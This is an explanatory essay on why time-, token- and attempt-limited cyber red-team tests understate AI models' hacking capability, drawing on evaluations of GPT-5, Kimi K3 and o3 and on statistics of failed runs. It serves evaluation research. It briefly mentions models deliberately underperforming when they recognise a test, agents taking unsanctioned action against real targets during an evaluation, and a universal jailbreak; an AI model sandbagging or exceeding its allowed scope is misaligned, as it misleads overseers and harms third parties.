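# How time-limited red-team tests underestimate the cyber capability of AI models

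## What a time-limited cyber red-team test is and how its result is used

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to learn what a hostile attacker could do. In a cyber red-team test of an AI model, the model is the attacker. Testers give a large language model hacking problems to solve, either alone or as an expert's assistant, and record how far it gets. Developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their own models. Tests are also run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and contractors such as Irregular, a security firm formerly named Pattern Labs. The results inform release decisions because developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards.

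What a model achieves in a test depends on its instructions, tools and computing power, and sometimes on further training. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, and *under-elicitation* is doing too little of it, so that testers measure less capability than the model has. A time-limited test is prone to under-elicitation because it ends when the date arrives or the budget runs out, even if testers are still finding more. If a model breaks into a simulated network during the test, testers know it can do so, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a few more days. The result is therefore a lower bound on the model's capability, and the upper limit remains unknown.

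### Exercises, ranges and open-ended testing

The simplest cyber test is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained hacking exercise that the model solves by finding a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released with the model, describes more than 100 CTFs, from high-school to professional difficulty. In a web task, the flag is on a virtual machine with vulnerable software, which the model must exploit over the network until it can run its own code on the machine. Scoring needs no expert, because the string either matches the flag or does not. The drawback is that CTFs test a narrow range of skills. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and argue that existing evaluations concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and often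 overlook reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (staying inside a network after the break-in).

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack needs many linked steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Because the steps come in order, testers can record partial progress. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* plots the average number of completed steps against the number of tokens used (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), up to a maximum, or token budget, of 100 million per run. A success curve similarly shows the share of attempts that have succeeded by each point in the budget. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, a larger budget would probably have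 brought more successes. AISI cautions that a stalled run is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may be unable to keep a long plan going.

In open-ended red-teaming, experts get a broad goal, such as finding out whether the model can help to write malware, rather than a list of tasks. They use their judgment about what to try and what counts as serious. Microsoft's AI Red Team tested GPT-5 for several weeks, using more than 70 internal experts and an automated tool, across 18 areas of harm that included offensive cyber content. The team's qualitative finding was that attacks over several turns, tailored to the model, occasionally succeeded, but took a lot of effort and generally produced output of moderate severity.

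Such a verdict is hard to turn into a number because nobody can count everything that 70 experts might have tried, so a score would have no denominator. When an expert and a model find a weakness together, it is unclear how much the model contributed unless a comparable group works without it. A different team would also have looked in different places, so last year's findings are a poor baseline for this year's model. OpenAI avoided part of the problem in a separate GPT-5 campaign on planning violent attacks, in which 25 specialists compared anonymised answers from GPT-5 and the older o3. They rated GPT-5 safer in 65% of comparisons. This ranked the two models but did not give the absolute level that a threshold requires.

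### One engagement, from access to release

Pattern Labs' test of GPT-5, which OpenAI summarises in the system card, followed the usual sequence.

An engagement starts when the developer gives testers access to the model, often including a variant that does not refuse harmful requests, since refusals would hide what the model can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without guardrails. Access comes with conditions. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text, though METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

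The testers then choose targets. Pattern Labs used 36 challenges, of which 18 were easy, 14 medium and four hard. They covered evading detection, attacking simulated networks, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The testers next set up the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when to call it again. Pattern Labs gave the model 50 turns per challenge and ran each challenge several times.

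GPT-5's solution to one challenge, which OpenAI's o3 had not solved, shows what an attempt can involve. The flag lay on a client computer that regularly fetched its proxy settings (the address of a machine that relays its traffic) from an open file server. GPT-5 first attacked the client directly and failed. It then scanned the network, found the file server, read the client's logs there and came across the key that the fictional company used to sign its security certificates. It briefly tried the web server and the proxy. Then it forged a certificate, edited the settings so that the client connected to the model's own machine, and requested the flag in place of the file that the client normally sent. Such exploration uses up turns, so a cap on turns limits how many wrong ideas a model can try.

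After the runs, experts read the transcripts to judge what the failures mean, and careful reading can make a failure more informative. METR also examined GPT-5 and found at least seven tasks where the model never succeeded and where METR was confident that the cause was the model's real limits, not a fault in the test.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 17 of the easy challenges and eight of the medium ones, and "did not solve any of the 4 hard challenges". That last result describes four exercises under a 50-turn cap, but two paragraphs later OpenAI writes of the model's "inability to solve hard challenges". Pattern Labs concluded from this inability that GPT-5 would offer limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. The next sentence makes the broader claim that the model "does not automate end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Yet in the same passage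 OpenAI reports that GPT-5 made significant progress on hard challenges that it did not finish.

The release decision also rested on OpenAI's own tests. The company ran 30 attempts at each of five range scenarios, and the main GPT-5 reasoning model solved none of them without hints. OpenAI warned that its CTF results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. Recent results from ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, also gave reason for caution. It had failed one light scenario in all 16 attempts before its own release, but with 30 attempts it succeeded once. OpenAI nevertheless stated without qualification that the GPT-5 series does not meet the threshold for High cyber risk, and its cyber section does not estimate how far the model's real ability might exceed the lower bound.

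OpenAI took the opposite approach to missing evidence in biology. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution because it thought the model was on the cusp of that threshold. A developer can therefore choose how to respond when tests don't show a capability, and its choice depends on how close to the threshold it believes the model is. However, that belief comes largely from the same limited tests.

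### How long testers get

Public documents only occasionally state how long evaluators had access to a model. The cases with the clearest dates involve METR, which mostly tests general autonomy. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model can complete it at a stated success rate. These cases show the schedules on which outside evaluators work, though they are not cyber red-team engagements.

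METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a saved version of the model still in development) one week before release, according to METR's note as reproduced by Longterm Wiki. METR dates that evaluation 27 February 2025. Six weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's 11 April summary of the report, cites eight people familiar with the matter who said staff and testing groups had just days for their evaluations. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, drawing on the same report, puts testing time at six months for GPT-4 and days for o3. The sources are anonymous and their complaint covers safety testing as a whole, so the report does not show how much time went to cyber testing.

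METR had three weeks to test GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Two other outside groups had two weeks to test for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that a model will read. For Pattern Labs, OpenAI gives the number of turns but no dates. METR also pointed out a problem that more time before release would not have solved. If it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to act would already have passed, because the risks it studies can arise while a company uses the model internally.

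The calendar length of a test can also overstate the working time. METR describes its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as lasting two weeks, and it published a log of the test. It received a first checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a second on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second was the final one. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Except for results marked as coming from an early checkpoint, everything in the published report dates from after the bug notice.

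The 2026 record is less complete. METR's June account of GPT-5.6 Sol lists what access METR had but not for how long. The Decoder reports that AISI researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that defeated its safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated its safety system, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. This was a test of safeguards rather than hacking ability, but the release schedule still limited what the testers could check.

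### The tester's position and the attacker's

Attackers don't work to such a schedule. Rodriguez and colleagues note that finding a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, can take months of expert research. Repeated attempts cost money, but not necessarily much. AISI put the price of one 100-million-token range run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far, but it is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run or modify it.

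| | Tester | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One to three weeks in the dated METR cases | Months, if the target is worth it |
| Attempts | A preset number, such as 10 or 30 | As many as the money allows |
| Tools | A scaffold ready by the start date | Anything available, with improvements between attempts |
| Choice of target | A fixed set of tasks or an agreed scope | The weakest of many real systems |
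| Legal limits | Authorised systems only | Ignores the law, but risks detection and arrest |
| Models with safeguards off | The developer often supplies them | Must jailbreak closed models; can strip safeguards from open ones |

AISI has disclosed that its agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. To prevent this and stay within legal limits, a tester has to confine the model, which also stops it from searching live targets for an easy one, as an attacker would. Some differences favour the tester. With closed models, the tester may have a version that no outsider can get, and real networks often have defenders who respond, which AISI's ranges lack.

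### The wording of the Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the US standards agency NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the two government institutes. The institutes do not say how long they tested. If they began on the day of release, they had at most a week to test the model and write the report.

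Kimi K3 was evaluated on two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench consists of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets, from triggering a flaw to arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall and reached code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on 20 on average. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, within the limit of 100 million tokens.

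The institutes limit their main finding to "preliminary cyber evaluations", in which Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the newest of the leading models with strong hacking skills. They report that they used a small set of benchmarks and that the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted them to a selection of their tests. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability comes from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than for other models. They also note that the range has no active defenders, no penalty for triggering alerts and a deliberate path to the goal.

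The institutes mention the token budget, but none of the limits they list is that more tokens, more attempts or a better scaffold might have raised the scores. AISI did make that point in its own study of other open-weight models, where it judged that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" their maximum capability because it had not pursued specific elicitation. Its one check was to raise the budget on its shorter tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, and each open model still matched the same closed models. This result supports the ranking but is little evidence of any model's maximum capability. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis once the weights were released.

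The conclusion from the range test depended on a single run. From one success in ten attempts, the institutes conclude that Kimi K3 "is capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", given a first foothold in the network. If that run had also failed, they would have had no grounds for this conclusion, even though the model would have been the same. The zero on ExploitBench supports the institutes' wording that Kimi K3 "failed to develop" such exploits. How much a run of zeros can rule out is a statistical question that depends on the number and kind of attempts.

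Press coverage soon dropped the qualifiers. A day later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), a South China Morning Post article, left "preliminary" out of its headline and called performance on evaluations "ability". The line beneath the headline gives Kimi K3 an "overall score" of 32.2%, which matches its result on ExploitBench alone. The Decoder's article on GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake when it described a second AISI range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, as "beyond GPT-5.5". The finding was only that no model had solved it yet. AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed both of its ranges.

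If a developer publishes a model's weights after mistaking its failure in a test for proof that it lacks the ability, the mistake can't be undone, because nobody can recall published weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot announced on 24 October that it had reduced the cyber-offensive capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it also plans to publish. If that model scored low on a short test, it could mean either that Moonshot had removed the ability or that the testers had failed to bring it out.

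## How much a run of failed attempts can prove

If Kimi K3's true success rate on the 32-step range is one in ten, as its single success suggests, another ten runs would all fail about 35% of the time, so a ten-run test could miss the ability by chance alone.

### The chance of missing an ability

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, meaning the result of one does not change the odds of the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n attempts fail and the test misses the ability is (1 − p)ⁿ.

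Testers usually have seen n failures and want to know how large p, the model's chance of success on each attempt, could still be. A common answer is the 95% upper limit, the value of p at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. For ten failures, solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives a p of about 26%. So after ten straight failures, a tester can't rule out with 95% confidence that the model succeeds one time in four.

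The "rule of three" approximates the 95% upper limit on the success rate p as 3/n after n failed attempts. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With few attempts the limit is not small, so the rule overestimates it. The rule gives 30% instead of 26% for ten failures, and 100% instead of 63% for three. By 30 failures the two figures nearly agree, at 10% and 9.5%.

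OpenAI's ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts before release, which by the same calculation put an upper limit of 17% on its success rate. In a later test, it succeeded 1 time in 30. If that was its true rate, it had a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row.

By the same formula, an attacker who can make more attempts than a tester is more likely to succeed. At a success rate of 2%, a tester with ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker with 200 attempts has a 98% chance of at least one. AISI put the cost of a long run on a cyber range with Claude Opus 4.6 at $85, so 200 attempts at that price would cost $17,000. The formula leaves out the risk that a defender notices an early failure.

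Researchers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes this measure as an optimistic bound on capability. That is fair for someone who needs a tool to work every time, but an attacker may need only one success and can make far more than k attempts.

### A flaw that o3 found in 8 runs out of 100

Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, reports how often OpenAI's o3 model found a real vulnerability that he had already found by hand. He had discovered it while auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it.

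Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code: the routine that sets up a user's session, the functions it calls, and the code that receives and sorts incoming requests. His prompt described ksmbd, told the model to look for use-after-free flaws, and asked it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He ran this 100 times, with no scaffold and no tools. o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66, and Heelan counts another 28 reports as false positives (the figures add up to 102). Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 runs out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

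He then gave o3 the code for every type of request, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. This time it found the flaw once.

| Success rate per run | Three runs all miss | Ten runs all miss | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 100 (o3, 3,300 lines) | 78% | 43% | 36 |
| 3 in 100 (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines) | 91% | 74% | 99 |
| 1 in 100 (o3, 12,000 lines) | 97% | 90% | 299 |

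A tester who had tried o3 three times on the shorter code would probably have concluded that it could not find the flaw. Even 100 runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Eight successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of 3.5% to 15%, so the 36 runs in the table could be anywhere from 19 to 84. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed all 100 of its runs, but its true rate could still be as high as just under 3%, which is about the rate its successor achieved.

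Among the reports that missed the known flaw in the longer code, Heelan came across a similar error in the code that logs a user off. Nobody had reported it before, and it became CVE-2025-37899 (CVE numbers identify publicly listed software flaws). If he had scored the runs automatically against the known flaw, he would have counted this discovery as a failure.

He found it only because he read the output, which he estimates had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50. Unlike a CTF, a search for unknown flaws has no automatic scoring, so someone has to check every report. A team with a few days may not get through 299 reports, so it can miss a success recorded in its own logs.

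### Attempts that fail together

Heelan's runs suit the formula well because each one started afresh from the same prompt. But the p he measured applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt and amount of code. The rate fell from 8 in 100 to 1 in 100 even though the model and the flaw stayed the same. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines a success probability only for a fixed agent configuration and a fixed grader. Heelan had not checked whether his prompt helped or hurt, and compared writing it to "saying a prayer". Another thousand runs would have measured that prompt's success rate more precisely, but would not have shown whether a different prompt worked better.

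This means (1 − p)ⁿ understates the chance that every attempt fails. Suppose that half of the scaffolds a team might build give a model a 30% chance of success per attempt, and the other half give it no chance. The average chance is 15%. Ten attempts, each with a freshly chosen scaffold, would all fail 20% of the time. A team that chooses one scaffold and runs it ten times would see only failures 51% of the time, because half the time it would have chosen one that cannot work. More runs with the same scaffold could not bring that figure below 50%.

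*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction for such grouping to test prompts that share a template. The correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. Ten attempts in one group count as about five independent ones if the correlation is only 0.1, and as fewer than two if it is 0.5. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but any positive correlation makes an unbroken run of failures more likely and therefore less informative.

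Adding up failures across different tasks creates a similar problem. Treating GPT-5's 30 failures on each of five range scenarios as 150 attempts at one task would give an upper limit of 2%, but the limit for any single scenario is 9.5%. The 2% limit would be valid only if the model had the same chance of success in every scenario, and that chance can vary widely between tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), small coding agents attempted 231 tasks repeatedly under several configurations. They solved between 22% and 25% of the tasks on average in each configuration, but they failed 135 tasks in every run and solved 13 in every run. If every task had carried the same chance of success of about 23%, only about ten would have remained unsolved after a dozen runs.

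This problem is worst in open-ended red-teaming. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would need a different operator, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over. After a single failed trial, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 95%. Three weeks of work by one team may therefore be only one sample of a strategy, and if it fails, most other teams might still have succeeded. This way of counting is not entirely unfair to experts, though, because a skilled person who adapts should succeed far more often per trial than a fixed prompt does.

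For attacks with many steps, how much a failure proves also depends on what the attacker loses by failing. Complete successes can be too rare to measure, so testers sometimes start the model from a prepared state at each stage of a task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier test of this kind, which measured models' ability to spread and sustain themselves, not their ability to hack. Two Gemini models had each failed all ten unguided runs at each of four stages. The reanalysis calculates how many tries at individual stages a model could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

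The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, because it must then pass all four stages in a row. It is only ten if the model keeps its progress, because it can retry each stage until it passes. With k stages, a small success probability p at each and a large number B of tries, the chance of finishing is roughly B × pᵏ when failure erases all progress and (Bp)ᵏ/k! when it erases none. An intruder who keeps stolen passwords and a foothold in the network after a failed step is closer to the second case.

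Even the smaller number is safe only if stage-by-stage success rates carry over to a real attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which they don't, because one hidden factor determines the outcome of every stage in a campaign. If two stages each succeed with probability r, the chance that both succeed is then also r, but multiplying their rates would give only r². They also cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates built from stages can understate how often a model completes the whole task.

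### Testers who must outdo attackers

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests of this kind can establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities, however many are run. When a model fails, nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers drew out its full ability, and further training, a new scaffold or a new way of using it might let it succeed.

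The main example is a benchmark of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write more data to a block of memory than it can hold. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. With a scaffold from the Naptime project, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them given several. Repeating the original test would only have produced a more precise estimate of the 5% success rate.

Barnett and Thiergart, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ask less of tests for misuse by people. Testers need to find only what an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it can do, so they must be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle if testers have something that attackers lack, such as a model without safety training or the means to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. That advantage lasts only while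 nobody steals the model's weights, and it largely disappears if the developer publishes them. Testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state's hackers. Barnett and Thiergart consider it "extremely likely" that existing evaluations overlook important threats or bring out less ability than the model has.

Strictly, the argument is correct, because no finite run of failures can show that a model's chance of success is zero under every possible method. But failures still carry some information, and Barnett and Thiergart claim only that a failure isn't strong evidence on its own. Its strength depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it.

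Kaur uses two rates, the chance q₁ that one trial succeeds against a model with the dangerous ability and the chance q₀ that it succeeds against a model without it. A failed trial multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, even odds fall to 1 to 9, so a single failure is quite informative. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the odds fall by only a third, because the test succeeds almost as often against models without the ability. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

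Three failed runs are much weaker evidence if a capable model succeeds only 8% of the time, as in Heelan's test. Assuming no false successes, they multiply the odds that the model is capable by 0.78, so a tester who began at 50% would end at 44%.

The formula requires an estimate of q₁. Kaur recommends estimating it with a positive control, in which testers run the same procedure on a reference model that they know has the ability and count how often they detect it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. The control can mislead if the model under test recognises an evaluation and deliberately underperforms while the reference model does not.

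In Heelan's experiment, o3 serves as a makeshift control because it found the flaw in 8 runs with the same prompt and code that he gave the other models. A model with o3's success rate would fail 100 runs in a row only about once in 4,000 experiments. Claude Sonnet 3.5's 100 failures are therefore good evidence that it was worse than o3 at this task with this prompt. The experiment can't show whether a prompt written for Claude would have closed the gap.

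A failure is also more informative when the testers have tried different methods. If each of five teams, working separately, would succeed half the time with a capable model, all five would fail only 3% of the time. A failure also tells us more if the success curve has flattened before the budget ends. When professionals with an unrestricted model have failed under these conditions, it is reasonable to expect an amateur with the same model and less time to fail too. This is much less reasonable for a well-funded intelligence service, or for amateurs a year later, when better scaffolds may be free to download.

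### Forecasting successes too rare to see

Some researchers try to estimate rare successes before any have occurred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe that a prompt that fails once usually has a small chance of working on another try, which they call its elicitation probability. For a specific output, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word fragment, without waiting for the output to appear.

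The forecast uses only the ten highest probabilities in the test set. The researchers convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p) and plot it against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Under extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, these points should lie close to a straight line. The researchers extend the line to estimate the highest probability among many more prompts than anyone has tested.

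Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, mostly about instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low in 34% of cases. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they falsely reassure developers.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts users will later send, and that the ten highest scores reveal the shape of the tail. It also doesn't account for users who change their approach after seeing what fails, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge real adversaries may do.

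Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others. They attribute such errors to two causes: the tail may curve away from the straight line, or the larger set may contain a rare kind of prompt missing from the test set, so that the line describes only the common kinds. Attackers make the second problem worse by looking for rare kinds of prompt. To reduce these errors, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

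Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior testers can miss when they try each request only once. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests with one response per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them with 10,000 responses per request.

To avoid so much sampling, the researchers alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling would need some 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one such answer. But harmless rewordings of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so even an accurate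 estimate applies only to the wording tested.

These methods would be difficult to apply to hacking. In the misuse experiments, the model often already has the information, and the uncertainty is about whether it will refuse. Weakening refusals does not help a model find a flaw that is beyond its ability. A long attack also has no single output whose probability researchers could calculate in advance, so they would have to estimate each approach's success rate by running it many times. At AISI's figure of $85 for a long run on a cyber range, 100 runs of each of 100 approaches would cost $850,000, and the sample would still omit any approach that attackers invent later.

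## How token, turn and time limits cut off successful attacks

A model's success rate p on a task depends on how long each attempt may run, which testers set in advance by capping its tokens, turns, hours or cost. If a model never breaks into a network before its 60-millionth token, its p is zero in a test that stops every attempt at 50 million tokens, no matter how many attempts the testers run.

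### What a stopped run tells the tester

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) builds the success curve from individual attempts. If attempt i first succeeds after using κᵢ tokens, it counts as 0 at every budget below κᵢ and as 1 from κᵢ on. An attempt that never succeeds counts as 0 at every budget. The curve's height at budget t is the average of these values, which is the share of attempts with κᵢ ≤ t.

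Suppose testers run ten attempts with a cap of 50 million tokens, and four succeed, after 1, 4, 12 and 40 million tokens. The curve is at 10% for a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 20% for 10 million and 40% for 50 million. For the other six attempts, the testers know only that κ is more than 50 million. It may be infinite, but the six failures don't prove that the model can't succeed with a larger budget. Statisticians call such observations censored. The same thing happens when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, because the researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long.

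The six stopped runs might still have failed with more tokens, because the model may have made a fatal error early on or settled on an approach that couldn't work. But if the success rate was still rising at the token cap, some of them were probably close to succeeding.

The context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once, also limits long attempts. The smallest window in the study by McFadyen and colleagues held 200,000 tokens, and a hacking agent fills that with commands and their output long before it has used 50 million tokens. In context compaction, the model summarizes the earlier turns and the scaffold replaces them with the summary, so the attempt can continue. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. Without compaction or something similar, an attempt stalls when the window is full, however large the token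 budget, and the success curve flattens for a reason unrelated to hacking skill. Even with compaction, a summary may omit a detail that turns out to matter hours later.

A cap on turns has the same effect as a cap on tokens, but the two are hard to compare because token use rises faster than the number of turns. The model processes its whole history again at every turn, and that history keeps growing. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 50 turns use about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns about 16 million, or about 34 times the tokens for five times the turns. If turns in a hacking exercise use similar numbers of tokens, the 50 turns that Pattern Labs gave GPT-5 for each challenge came to only about half a million tokens.

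Published scores often lack the figures needed for even this rough conversion. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on their benchmarks, including papers, developers' system cards and leaderboards. Of these, 69% didn't state a token budget, 77% didn't state a time limit and 93% didn't state a cap on turns. Some of these tests may have had no such limits, but readers can't tell which.

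### Tasks that fell only after 10 million tokens

Testers set low caps because more budget used to make little difference. Models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and soon stopped making progress, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 after a joint study with Irregular. The study compared models released in November 2025 with earlier ones. Each organisation ran a selection of its private hacking tasks with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, with similar context management.

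Older and newer models both did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more. The newer models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester with a 10-million-token cap would have marked them as unsolved. In a suite of 71 tasks, the size of the one that McFadyen and colleagues later analysed, 8% would be five or six tasks.

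AISI found that the success rate rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example of what this could mean for a safety decision, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in budget, or about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. If the trend held, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. The success rate cannot rise past 100%, but while it is low, testers have little reason to expect it to level off.

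Higher token limits cost testers more than attackers, because testers make many attempts across many tasks. Every run under AISI's 50-million-token limit cost less than $60, so an attempt with 1.25 billion tokens would cost up to about $1,500 at the same prices. An attacker with one valuable target could afford several such attempts. At $1,500 per attempt, a tester who wanted ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would need just over $1 million.

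AISI lists three limitations of the study. It covers only cyber tasks, so results may differ in other fields. AISI could not measure how much of the gain came from the scaffold's design and how much from the models, although newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold. Finally, there were enough attempts to show that larger budgets help, but too few to estimate success rates precisely, and the curves might shift with a larger sample. The small sample does little to weaken the main conclusion, because a single success at 40 million tokens shows that a lower cap would have cut off a successful attempt. But it makes the 8% figure uncertain, because a task first solved late might, with more attempts, also have been solved early by luck.

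### Why caps remove the longest tasks first

A token cap is more likely to cut off successes on tasks that take humans longer. *More compute, more capability*, which AISI published in July 2026, covers 78 of the institute's CTFs and 211 software tasks from METR. For each task, it compares the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it with the time a skilled human would need. The token count is proportional to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0.

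With an exponent of 1.0, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and with 0.7 it needs about 1.6 times as many. A 20-hour task would therefore need 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise more steeply than the fitted exponents imply, so they are at best a loose guide.

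Because AISI used the successful attempt with the fewest tokens for each task, agents wasting tokens cannot alone explain the pattern. The fit excludes tasks that no agent solved within the available budget. If these are mostly long tasks that need many tokens, the true relationship is steeper than the fitted one. AISI adds that individual tasks vary widely around the trend and that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

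No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour range, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who capped runs at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that finish the range in several runs out of ten with 100 million.

### Time horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

If caps remove the longest tasks first, they also lower a model's time horizon. AISI tracks the horizon at 80% success on its short cyber tasks and allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explained in May 2026 that the low cap is deliberate, because a fixed cap keeps results comparable over the years and because the newest models succeed too often without it to calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the cap makes models look weaker than they are. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the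 six longest tasks on every attempt, but it solved the sixth that reliably only after AISI removed the cap.

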